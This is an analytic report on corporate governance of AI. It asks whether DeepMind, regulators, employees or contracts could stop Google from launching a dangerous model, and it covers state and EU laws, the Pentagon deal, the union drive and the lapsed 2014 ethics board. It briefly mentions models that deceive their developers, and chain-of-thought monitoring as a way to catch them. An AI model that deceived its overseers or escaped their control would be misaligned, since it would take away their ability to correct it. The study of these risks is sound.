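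It is much easier to see whether Hassabis keeps his seat than whether he uses it. Successful influence may leave no trace, because colleagues drop a bad plan before anyone writes it down, and outsiders can't tell that apart from having no influence. The fairest approach is probably to look for decisions that went against Google's commercial interests, such as postponing a launch or refusing a contract, and for evidence that his advice was the reason. Hassabis gave up the chief executive's post in August 2026, while Google's flagship model was running late, so his hold on the seat also needs checking.

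### What Hassabis and Suleyman say about stopping

Both men have said in public when they think AI developers should stop or slow down. Hassabis has talked mostly about a pause in which the whole field slows down together. In Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, an interview about shortages and other limits on AI's growth, he said that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast". At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause on bigger models if all the other big AI companies would join. He answered "I think so", according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), which quotes the writer Robert Wright's newsletter. He added that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI came close.

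Hassabis has kept to roughly that position. In his July essay, he wrote that people can deal with the technical risks only if they give themselves enough time, and that they are not doing so. He wanted the watchdog to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan to slow AI development. Hassabis responded that the "direction is correct", but that the details needed refining (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026).

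The condition in Chang's question, that everyone else joins, is reasonable for a pause. If Google stopped alone, its rivals would carry on, and the world might get the same systems a little later from a less careful company. The condition makes much less sense in the test case, because a Gemini model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whatever OpenAI does, and Google can keep that model off the market by itself. Someone could sincerely support a pause across the whole field and still never halt a single model, so Hassabis's statements don't show what he would do if he wanted to stop a launch and Pichai disagreed.

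Suleyman talks more, and more bluntly, about stopping particular systems. He runs a division of Microsoft, so he already has the kind of inside position that Hassabis recommends. In November 2025 he launched a "humanist superintelligence" team there, with Simonyan as chief scientist (Fortune, 2025). Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities. Suleyman told Albergotti that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission" (*Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, 2025).

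A month later he pledged that Microsoft would stop work on any system with "the potential to run away from us" until it could prove that the system would remain safe, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025).

The pledge barely constrained Microsoft at the time. Suleyman had just said that his team was "a good year or two" away from producing frontier models, the most capable kind, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). Taken literally, the pledge is demanding, because nobody knows how to prove that a very capable system will stay safe. But it applies only if Microsoft decides that a system has the potential to run away, and an optimistic company could keep deciding that its systems don't.

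Microsoft AI then published a code of conduct in September 2026, a 37-page draft meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The code covers how Microsoft's models should behave, and Herrera describes a clear chain of command and a set of constraints. A model that reliably obeys people is easier to stop, but its good behaviour doesn't settle who at Microsoft should give the order.

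By November Suleyman was calling AI that improves AI a dangerous capability. Abhijith (2026), in *Really, really nervous*, pointed out that Microsoft was still racing to the frontier of AI and putting AI agents into Windows 11. On 30 November Suleyman told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). Aligning a model means getting it to pursue what people actually want. His advice was meant for other companies as well as Microsoft, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft AI chief* (2026).

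The 2026 wording is weaker in that it no longer specifies who has to prove what. In 2025, Microsoft was supposed to prove a system safe before continuing. Suleyman made both remarks in interviews, so he may not have intended any change.

Under either version, Suleyman can halt his own team's work only as long as his superiors at Microsoft support him. An agreement with other laboratories would at least make it more awkward for Microsoft to withdraw that support. In his September interview with Herrera, Suleyman said it was time for laboratories to coordinate and to disclose to responsible third parties how capable their models are. He declined to say whether Microsoft was involved in any upcoming safety pact.

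## The case for checks the owner cannot dismiss

Alex Turner, who was a research scientist at Google DeepMind until 9 June 2026, argues in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that DeepMind's experiment in governance has failed. He concludes that "society cannot rely on ethics-motivated people standing firm", and he wants binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve and, eventually, legislation.

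DeepMind's founders asked for a binding contract, and Google was free to refuse. In practice, a check that doesn't need Google's consent has to come from a law, a regulator or the staff acting together. Google can't repeal a statute, and it can't fire a thousand researchers without wrecking the laboratory it paid for. But in the test case, anyone trying to stop the launch also has to hear about the dangerous finding, have some power over the company that decides, and use that power in time.

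### Which company the law binds

The main laws on the most capable models are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, which comes with a code of practice for general-purpose models. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and an Illinois law takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

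The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places duties on a "frontier developer", meaning whoever trained, or began to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Affiliates include a parent company and any other company under the same parent, so a frontier developer with little revenue of its own still has the heavier duties if its parent's revenue is above the threshold.

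The owner's revenue counts, but the owner has no duties unless it also trained the model. For Gemini, the developer is probably Google LLC, though Alphabet could in principle arrange its companies differently. Which company is the developer hardly matters in a dispute between DeepMind and Google, because California treats the developer as a single body with one published safety policy. The policy must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding on a release, but the developer chooses who makes the decision. Google's managers would break the law by overruling DeepMind only if Google's policy had given DeepMind the final decision.

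New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that define a large developer by its revenue instead of its computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says the law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. The law therefore applies to a model trained in London once New Yorkers can use it.

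The EU's definition fits a laboratory and its owner better. The AI Act binds the "provider", which can be a company that has someone else develop a model and then puts it on the market under its own name. Gemini carries Google's name, so the duties very likely fall on Google, the company that wants to launch. Google has also signed the code of practice published in July 2025, which is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act.

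### Whether anyone can order a halt

SB 53 gives nobody the power to stop a release. A model that could give expert help with a biological weapon, and so contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, fits the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. If Google found this risk in a model, it would have to publish a summary of its assessment and the results, but it could do so on launch day and black out details to protect trade secrets or public safety. It wouldn't have to report the finding as a safety incident, because an incident generally requires actual harm or a model that deceives its developer outside a test.

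The most useful provision requires large developers to follow their own published policies. If Google promised never to release a model above a certain level of danger, releasing one would be illegal. But the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.1% of the value of a $1 billion launch, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Google can also rewrite the policy, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Enforcement also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

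The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Hassabis made a similar objection to limits set in advance. A law could answer both by letting a regulator decide case by case whether to stop a launch. New York came closer to this with the bill its legislators passed in June 2025, which would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later negotiations replaced much of the text with language from California's law, which has no such ban.

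New York's law is still somewhat tougher than California's. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Chip Dispatch puts the fine for repeat violations at up to $3 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the state financial regulator's broad powers to make and enforce rules. In November, the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

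The EU has the strongest powers. Under the code, a signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the serious risks acceptable by criteria it writes itself. The AI Act, which underlies the code, gave the European Commission power from August 2026 to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine for refusing is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 3% would be more than $10 billion. The order would cover only the European market, so Google could still launch the model elsewhere.

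The US government has already halted a model without any such law. In June 2026 an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules, as Axios reported. The order showed that a government can act within hours, whoever owns the laboratory. But it left the decision to officials who had no agreed test for when a model was safe enough, which is a poor basis for a permanent system.

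Hassabis proposed his standards body a few weeks later. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that American brokerage firms fund and a federal agency oversees. At first, laboratories would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the US market. The body would eventually write its own secret tests so laboratories couldn't train their models to pass them.

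A compulsory test would handle the test case better than either state law. DeepMind wouldn't have to persuade Pichai, because Google couldn't launch a model that had failed. But during the voluntary stage, a company that expected to fail could withhold its model from the testers until launch. The industry would probably provide most of the money, which might make the testers reluctant to fail their largest funders. The test would also come too late to prevent accidents during training or internal use. Hassabis told Axios he wanted the body running before the end of 2026, which is ambitious because it needs the support of both Washington and his competitors.

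The state laws may not last. Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI despite President Trump's warnings against it. A draft federal bill would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). SB 53 already doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. Google can also lobby legislatures to change the laws.

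### Who can warn the regulator

A regulator can't act on a test result it hasn't seen, so it matters whether employees may disclose one. SB 53 lets employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share what comes through it with their directors every quarter.

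These provisions protect employees who report to officials or insiders, but not those who talk to a newspaper. Researchers in London may also fall outside the ban on gagging contracts, because it binds the developer and their employer may be a different Alphabet company. A California court might overlook the difference, but few people would want to risk their career on that.

New York's final AI safety law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The EU protects workers who report breaches of the AI Act and, in some emergencies, workers who go public. DeepMind's main office is outside the EU, so its staff there depend mostly on British law. That law protects workers who report a danger to health or safety through the proper channels, and it voids any contract term that would prevent such a report.

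DeepMind's contracts restricted much more than the sharing of trade secrets. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned over its military work, published an employment agreement that barred staff for life from sharing negative opinions of DeepMind. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a sympathetic account of the staff's campaign, reports that the company now wants to amend the clause in existing contracts too. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) says other employees were objecting in November to terms that could silence them after they left. Even if a court would refuse to enforce such a clause against a genuine safety warning, a worried employee would need to find a lawyer to learn that.

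### From Maven to the Pentagon deal

Employees can sometimes make Google give up something it wants without a regulator's help. The best evidence is Project Maven, a contract to analyze drone video. In 2018, thousands of employees signed a petition against it, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

Turner tried to repeat that success in 2026 with a different method. This account is his own, and he had a strong view of how the campaign should have ended. He began in January, after federal immigration officers killed at least two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to their department. He soon widened the campaign to include the Pentagon, which was pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models.

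Turner thought Google could ignore a hundred ordinary engineers but not the few people it couldn't replace, so he addressed a petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project. He collected about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google's research staff within a couple of days. Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. In March, Dean signed a court brief backing Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms. Turner believes the brief made the Pentagon warier of Google by reminding officials of Maven.

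Turner also wrote a 25-page counterproposal, partly on days he took as holiday. It set out contract terms against autonomous targeting without human control and against untargeted profiling. It also proposed a seven-person review body, with two seats for Google's cloud business. The body could only give advice and could delay a contract by no more than ten days. Turner wanted to make overriding it embarrassing but still possible, so any override by management would appear in a yearly report to all of Google's AI staff. Anyone who wanted to close the body would have to give notice and disclose its unresolved findings.

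Over lunch in March, Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not pursue the idea. Turner then sent the plan directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but warned that an answer would take months. The senior staff never gave him one. In April, Google signed a deal allowing the Pentagon to use Gemini for any lawful purpose. Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 one night.

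He infers from the final terms that Dean never threatened to resign, but admits this is a guess. He also accepts that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, so Google would have had to walk away from the deal. His account of what happened to his own document is more reliable. Hassabis passed it on, but that was apparently not enough to get an answer before Google signed.

Turner also signed a wider open letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. It had close to 600 signatures when news of the likely deal leaked, and later about 1,000, according to an anonymous DeepMind researcher quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, resigned with a letter described in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*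 (Collins), but the deal stood.

After years of layoffs, employers fear a threat to quit less than they did in 2018, and some companies hope that AI will replace engineers. Google had also dropped its 2018 weapons pledge. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Google also never clearly told staff that it was negotiating, so some hadn't heard of the letter.

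Those changes help explain why fewer people signed. Workers may also have had other worries, such as layoffs. In July 2026 union leaders delivered a petition with 4,500 signatures asking for layoff protections, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). The comparison is rough because the Pentagon letter had less time to spread.

The consequences of refusing probably mattered more than the number of signatures. When Google left Maven, it mostly lost money. By April 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing similar terms, while OpenAI and xAI had accepted them. Google could tell its staff that refusing would endanger other business and that the military would still get its AI from a rival, neither of which an internal petition of any size can change.

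### The union drive

On 5 May 2026, a week after news of the deal, DeepMind staff in London asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite. The unions would represent about 1,000 staff, according to Fortune (2026). Unlike a petition, which management can read and set aside, a recognised union can keep negotiating and, if talks fail, organise a lawful strike.

Google declined on 20 May but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). After the talks went badly, the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that decides such disputes, on 12 November to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in Wired, quotes a union official's complaint that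 Google had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith from the outset. It has also let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices after a new law gave unions a right of entry, according to Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026).

By 1 December the organisers expected a vote soon, and Steinhorn said 1,200 staff were involved. Even if the unions win the vote, they might not get what they want. Organisers hope for a right to refuse work they object to on ethical grounds, such as building technology that lets armies automate killing. Google says the union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday. Google is largely right under British law, because compulsory recognition covers pay, hours and holidays. A union can ask for more, but Google would have to agree.

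The staff still have some informal power. DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, and according to Steinhorn the laboratory hasn't laid anyone off in years. Liguori thinks Google couldn't withstand a strike by the people who maintain Gemini, although she doesn't claim that one is close.

### Politics and technical risk

It is less clear that staff would use this power to stop a dangerous model. The Communication Workers Union said the DeepMind workers wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Turner's campaign began with immigration enforcement, and the Maven campaign was about drones. These are reasonable concerns, but none of the campaigns started with a worrying test result, and a model that helps amateurs make pathogens may never become a political cause inside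 Google.

Turner also made a technical argument. Developers can sometimes catch a model deceiving them by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but he expects nobody with the right training to be reading it on a classified military network. This is a real safety concern, and it suggests that political and technical objections can overlap. Staff can protest only about what they know, and a military contract is more likely to reach the newspapers than a laboratory's test results.

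Organised staff can also push for unsafe decisions. At OpenAI, staff pressure helped overturn the board's dismissal of Altman. Google's researchers own shares and have spent months on each model, so many may want it to launch.

Timing makes the problem worse. The London drive took more than six months to go from a letter to a ballot application, while a dispute over a test result might last a week. Even the right to refuse work would do little during such a dispute, because the model is already finished and Google needs only a few willing engineers to release it.

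## Do promises made at a sale bind the buyer?

DeepMind's founders had the most power over Google in the weeks before they sold, because they could still refuse. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for the Economist's magazine 1843, that the company had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. Facebook also wanted the company. The founders used their position to get Google to promise that it would accept an ethics and safety board and keep DeepMind's technology out of military use.

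The four views on who should have final authority differ first on how much such promises are worth. Anyone who wants a legally independent laboratory has to believe that a contract can permanently bind an owner. Defenders of the owner can reply that it has to be able to adapt when circumstances change. Hassabis came to think that trust was worth more than contract terms, and people who want a regulator to decide expect a company to get out of almost any agreement it has signed.

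### The board

The day after Google bought DeepMind, The Information reported that DeepMind had made a joint ethics board a condition of the deal and that the board would write rules for what Google could do with the technology, according to *Google's DeepMind acquisition might be about search, not robots*.

Five years later, a person familiar with the transaction told Hodson that the two sides had also signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, in the year before the purchase. Senior barristers in London had drafted it. Under the agreement, a panel called the Ethics Board would control DeepMind's core AGI technology whenever it was created, and Google could not take over the intellectual property on its own. The same person considered this solid legal backing rather than a cosmetic concession. Another source, close to both companies, said that all three founders sat on the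 board.

Nobody has published the contract, and Hodson's account of it comes from one unnamed source among the 25 people he spoke to for the article. DeepMind refused to answer his detailed questions about the contract and said only that ethics oversight had been "a priority for us from the earliest days".

DeepMind kept the board's membership secret as well. The Guardian repeatedly asked who was on it, what it discussed and whether it had ever met. According to an article reposted in *Deep Mind* (2018), the newspaper got only one on-the-record answer, at a press conference in January 2016, when Hassabis said, "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well."

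Outsiders know much about only one of the safety board's meetings, which took place in August 2015 at SpaceX, the rocket company run by Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind. Four months later, Musk helped found OpenAI. A safety board can hardly work when its members need to see the laboratory's most sensitive plans and one of them is about to back a competitor. The board also had very little to do, because its main power would begin only when somebody built AGI, which most researchers in 2015 thought was decades away. Its members therefore had little reason to keep meeting.

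Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, summarizes the board's history as "one informal meeting; then effectively abandoned", in a timeline that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. If Kirsch is right, the board was already finished when Hassabis told the Guardian that it was progressing very well. Hassabis may have expected to revive it, or may have been thinking of the nine-seat board then under discussion. Because of the secrecy, no outsider could check his claim, and years passed before anyone could show that the promise had lapsed.

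The Advanced Technology Review Council took over the review of DeepMind's work in 2021. The Verge noted that the Wall Street Journal's report on the change did not say what had become of the 2014 board. Suleyman, by then a Google executive, sat on the new council, and DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, was about to join him, according to Fudzilla (2021). So DeepMind had at least some representation among the Google executives.

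Unlike the board it seems to have replaced, the council had decisions to make straight away, because it reviewed new projects and products. A panel of Google executives that examines a dangerous model before launch could do more good than an independent panel that has nothing to decide until AGI exists.

### What the contract might still do

The Review Agreement's value depends on how long it runs, who can enforce it and whether it is still in force, but nobody outside the two companies knows any of these things.

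Whether the agreement binds Google depends on who can enforce it. If Google and DeepMind were the only parties, Google has controlled both sides since it bought DeepMind and can cancel the agreement whenever it likes. The founders may also have signed in their own names, which would have given them a claim that Google couldn't cancel alone. English law, which London barristers would most likely have used, also lets a contract give rights to people who haven't signed it, as long as it identifies them. The lawyers could have given every member of the Ethics Board a right to sue, but it isn't known whether they did.

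Even with such a right, the founders were badly placed to use it because they worked for the company they would have had to sue. Hodson also reports that they were nearing the end of their earn-out, the period a seller must stay to collect the full payment, which Alphabet had reportedly extended by two years. He puts the value of Hassabis's stock at around £100 million. Those stakes would deter most people from suing their employer over a board that had stopped meeting.

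The reorganisations also make it less clear whether the agreement still applies. When Google became part of Alphabet in 2015, Google kept its obligations, but Alphabet had not signed the 2014 agreement because it did not yet exist. 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google* said only that the contract "presumably" applied to the new structure. The merger with Google Brain in 2023 probably mattered more. The agreement covered DeepMind's technology, but Gemini comes from a combined unit whose staff work for other Alphabet companies. If Google LLC owns the Gemini models, the contract could still be valid without covering any technology now in development.

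The agreement might not help in the test case even if it did cover Gemini. The Ethics Board's control depended on AGI, and Hassabis sets a high bar for that. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), he says his test is whether a system could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had. A model could give a would-be terrorist serious help with a pathogen long before it passed that test, and Google could then launch it without breaking the agreement. An owner with the right to decide whether a system counts as AGI could also keep saying that it doesn't yet.

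The founders spent the years after 2015 bargaining for another structure, which is perhaps the best clue to what the contract was worth. This doesn't prove that the agreement was worthless, because they wanted control over more than AGI. But if they had been confident that they already held the most important right, they would have had less reason to plan an exit.

### The ban on military use

According to Perrigo, Hassabis also secured a second, simpler promise from Google, that DeepMind's AI would never be used for military or weapons purposes. In an April 2025 question to Hassabis, Perrigo said that he had signed a contract to that effect, and Hassabis answered without disputing the description. That is reasonable evidence that the contract existed, but not of how it was worded. Alan Eustace, a former Google executive, remembers a vaguer understanding that the firm would take an ethical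 approach to AI, according to ITPro's *Demis Hassabis*.

In June 2018, after staff protests over Project Maven, Google published its own version, the AI Principles. It said it would refuse projects "likely to cause overall harm" (Fortune, 2018). A section headed "Applications we will not pursue" ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", according to Turner (2026) in *Why I left Google DeepMind*.

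The principles applied to all of Google, not just to DeepMind's technology as the 2014 promise had. But the 2014 promise, as Perrigo describes it, excluded all military work, while the principles still allowed Google to sell an army translation software or a system for scheduling truck repairs. DeepMind itself went further that year, when the laboratory, Hassabis and Legg signed the same pledge against lethal autonomous weapons as Jeff Dean.

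For a while the principles seem to have cost Google money. Turner credits them with its decision to drop a bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract in 2018, although Google also said at the time that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) cites the company's refusal to release a general-purpose facial recognition service "despite potential business opportunities". No outsider could have sued Google for doing otherwise, but it had made a public commitment and its staff had just shown that they would protest, which was apparently enough to make it comply.

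The older promise, made in 2014, that DeepMind's AI would never serve military purposes had probably failed well before Google changed anything in public. In August 2024 TIME reported that Google's cloud business was selling services, including AI developed inside DeepMind, to several militaries, and that nearly 200 of the laboratory's workers had objected. The workers thought the sales broke Google's AI rules, which is debatable because it depends on what the customers did with the software. The sales are much harder to reconcile with the 2014 promise, which ruled out military use altogether.

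On 4 February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. "Our values and our intent has not changed," he told Axios (*Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025), adding that a project's benefits would have to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

Hassabis gave Perrigo two reasons for the change. The first was that the world had become more dangerous, and nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win. The second was that capable AI had become widely available through models such as DeepSeek and Llama, which anyone can download and use for anything. He said Google would therefore concentrate its custom government work on areas where it was the best in the world, like cyber defence and biosecurity, and he called helping there a moral duty.

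The first reason is serious, and plenty of people who dislike weapons changed their minds about defence work after Russia invaded Ukraine. The second is weaker than it looks. If an army can download a nearly equivalent model for free, Google's refusal protects nobody, but it doesn't endanger the democracies either, because their armies can download the model too. Google's help matters most where its models are clearly better than the free ones, and the argument from availability doesn't apply in those cases.

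Hassabis also told Perrigo that "nothing's changed about our principles", since Google had always weighed benefits against harms. Turner replies that a rule only counts as a principle if it binds you before the tempting case comes up. Turner's argument is stronger, because a journalist or an employee could check whether Google had built a targeting system but not whether it had weighed the benefits and harms properly. Case-by-case weighing can still be careful, and may even lead to better decisions than a fixed list.

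Google could still refuse work under the looser rule. In February 2026 it pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits 100 million drone swarm*. Turner, who quotes Bloomberg's report on this, accepts it as a sign that Google's review process sometimes affects its decisions. But Google officially attributed the withdrawal to a lack of "resourcing", so it doesn't help employees who later want to cite it as a precedent for refusing work on ethical grounds.

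### Any lawful purpose

Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April 2026, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Google told Bloomberg that it had amended an existing contract. Neither side has released the full text, but news organisations have reported these terms:

- The Pentagon may use Google's AI on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".
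- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.
- Both sides agree that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight.
- Google gets no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", a clause quoted in Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*.

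So Google can't veto a lawful use. It could presumably object to an unlawful one, but only if it found out about it. The spokesperson described the arrangement as access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model. With an ordinary API, the requests go to the provider, which can scan them for abuse. Turner guesses that Google will instead install servers inside a closed military network, because no commander would send classified plans to a commercial data centre. If so, Google won't be able to see any of the requests.

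Experts told Nolan that the third term, which resembles the old ban, places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Its "should not" is weaker than "may not", and the parties set no consequence for violating it. The word "lawful" also excludes less than it seems to, because current American law lets officials buy personal data from commercial brokers and have an AI system assemble it into profiles, which would in practice be mass surveillance.

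Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, read the term on filters to mean that Google must remove a technical safeguard if it blocks something lawful that the government wants to do. He told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain a guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance and that Google's did not. But he cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, so the rest might undo that guarantee.

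DeepMind's founders faced a similar problem in 2017, when they could not explain how they would stop Google from misusing a system it already had. In 2026 Google was the supplier, and it agreed by contract to give up most of its say over what the customer did next.

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the company's position in a memo to staff the day after the signing. "We have proudly worked with defense departments since Google's earliest days," he wrote (Miller, 2026, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*). He agreed with what he called the consensus that today's AI is unsuitable for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. He argued that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies" (Financial Times, quoted in The Verge's *Google defends allowing US military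 use of AI for classified operations*). Google's spokesperson gave milder examples of the work, such as logistics, translation for diplomats and fleet maintenance.

Walker did not confirm that the contract existed or explain how anyone would check, on a classified network, that the Pentagon was keeping to the consensus he described. His remark about Google's earliest days may well be accurate, and it is compatible with the 2018 principles, which never banned all defence work. But it leaves out the promise to DeepMind, which was supposed to be an exception.

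A better argument for the veto clause than those in the memo is that an elected government, unlike a software company, answers to voters and courts for how it fights. Most people would be uneasy if Pichai could switch off a system in the middle of a military operation because he disliked the plan. That is a fair reason to keep Google out of individual decisions, but not to stop it from ruling out whole categories of use beforehand and declining the contract if the Pentagon refused. The 2018 principles had more or less committed Google to doing that. The clause also offers little reassurance to people who want an outside body to have the last word, because here the government is the customer.

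### Four things that hold a promise in place

A buyer's promise tends to last if it names a beneficiary who has an interest in seeing it kept and the right to sue, if the buyer would lose something by breaking it, and if enough people know the terms to notice a breach.

A promise that DeepMind made to hospitals illustrates the first two. Suleyman wrote in 2016 that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind's health business, and DeepMind gave the hospitals three days' notice. Hodson thought the promise seemed broken. DeepMind replied that the hospitals' contracts would move to Google only with their consent. Suleyman's public statement did not stop the takeover, but each hospital had its own contract and could refuse to let it move to Google.

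The penalty matters because courts usually order whoever breaks a contract to make good the other side's financial loss. If Google ignored the Ethics Board, or sold DeepMind's AI to an army, the founders might lose no money. A careful lawyer would therefore have written in a consequence, such as a large payment to a charity or the return of the technology to a separate company. English courts will generally enforce an agreed sum unless it is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. A court can also order someone to keep a promise. It will do so more readily for a ban than for a duty to keep a committee running, so the promise not to sell to armies was stronger in this respect than the promise of an Ethics Board.

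| | Ethics and safety board | Ban on military use |
|---|---|---|
| Named beneficiary | Possibly the founders, as board members | Possibly DeepMind or the founders in 2014; nobody under the 2018 principles |
| Right to sue | Unknown, and no known lawsuit | Unknown for 2014; very unlikely for the 2018 principles |
| Penalty | None known | None known |
| Publicity | Poor: secret members, and a contract that surfaced only in 2019 | Good from 2018 to 2025, while the principles included the ban |
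| Outcome | One known meeting, then apparently abandoned | Some refusals of business, then removal in 2025 |

Neither promise bound Google well, and the main difference between them was publicity. The board lapsed without anyone outside noticing. The weapons ban lasted almost seven years in its published form, and Google had to remove it publicly and send Hassabis to explain why. Publicity offers some protection because it makes such a change embarrassing, but a company willing to accept the embarrassment can still go ahead.

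Neither story is a case of a parent company overruling its laboratory's decision to halt work. When Google dropped the weapons ban, it changed what customers could do with its AI, and it isn't clear that Google overrode the laboratory, since Hassabis helped write the announcement. Mowshowitz says he could have accepted the change if Pichai had simply overruled Hassabis, and he blames Hassabis mainly for insisting that nothing had changed. Someone can also think that Google should sell AI to the Pentagon and still want it to stop a model that helps amateurs make pathogens.

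The term on safety filters comes closest to the test case. Filters are one of the main ways a company keeps a capable model from giving dangerous help, and Google has agreed to adjust them for the Pentagon on request. The Pentagon already has weapons far more dangerous than Gemini, so this hardly raises the risk of an amateur attack. But once the servers are inside a classified network, if the model were later found to be unsafe, Google could only ask the Pentagon to switch it off, unless the unpublished terms let Google require it.

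In 2014, the founders could have asked Google to sign with an outside trust instead of a company it was about to own, name the trust as the beneficiary, publish the terms and set a penalty for breaking them. Ben & Jerry's got some of these protections when it sold to Unilever. Google might have refused, or offered less than it did. But AGI still sounded like science fiction to most buyers then, and the founders would never again have to give up so little for such terms.

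## Can outside panels survive inside a company?

An outside panel requires a company to give up much less control than an outside trust would. The company invites people it doesn't employ to review part of its work and give their opinions, but it usually keeps the final decision. DeepMind set up a panel for its health business in 2016, and Google set up one for AI in general in 2019, but neither still exists. OpenAI's board of directors had far more power than either panel, yet its attempt to remove the company's chief executive in 2023 failed.

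| | DeepMind Health's Independent Review Panel | ATEAC | OpenAI's board, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Investigate and publish | Advise | Dismiss the chief executive |
| Members | Nine outsiders at first | Eight outsiders, one of whom withdrew | Six directors, three of them outsiders |
| Access | Broad, with no confidentiality agreements | Never tested | Strong in law, but reliant on executives |
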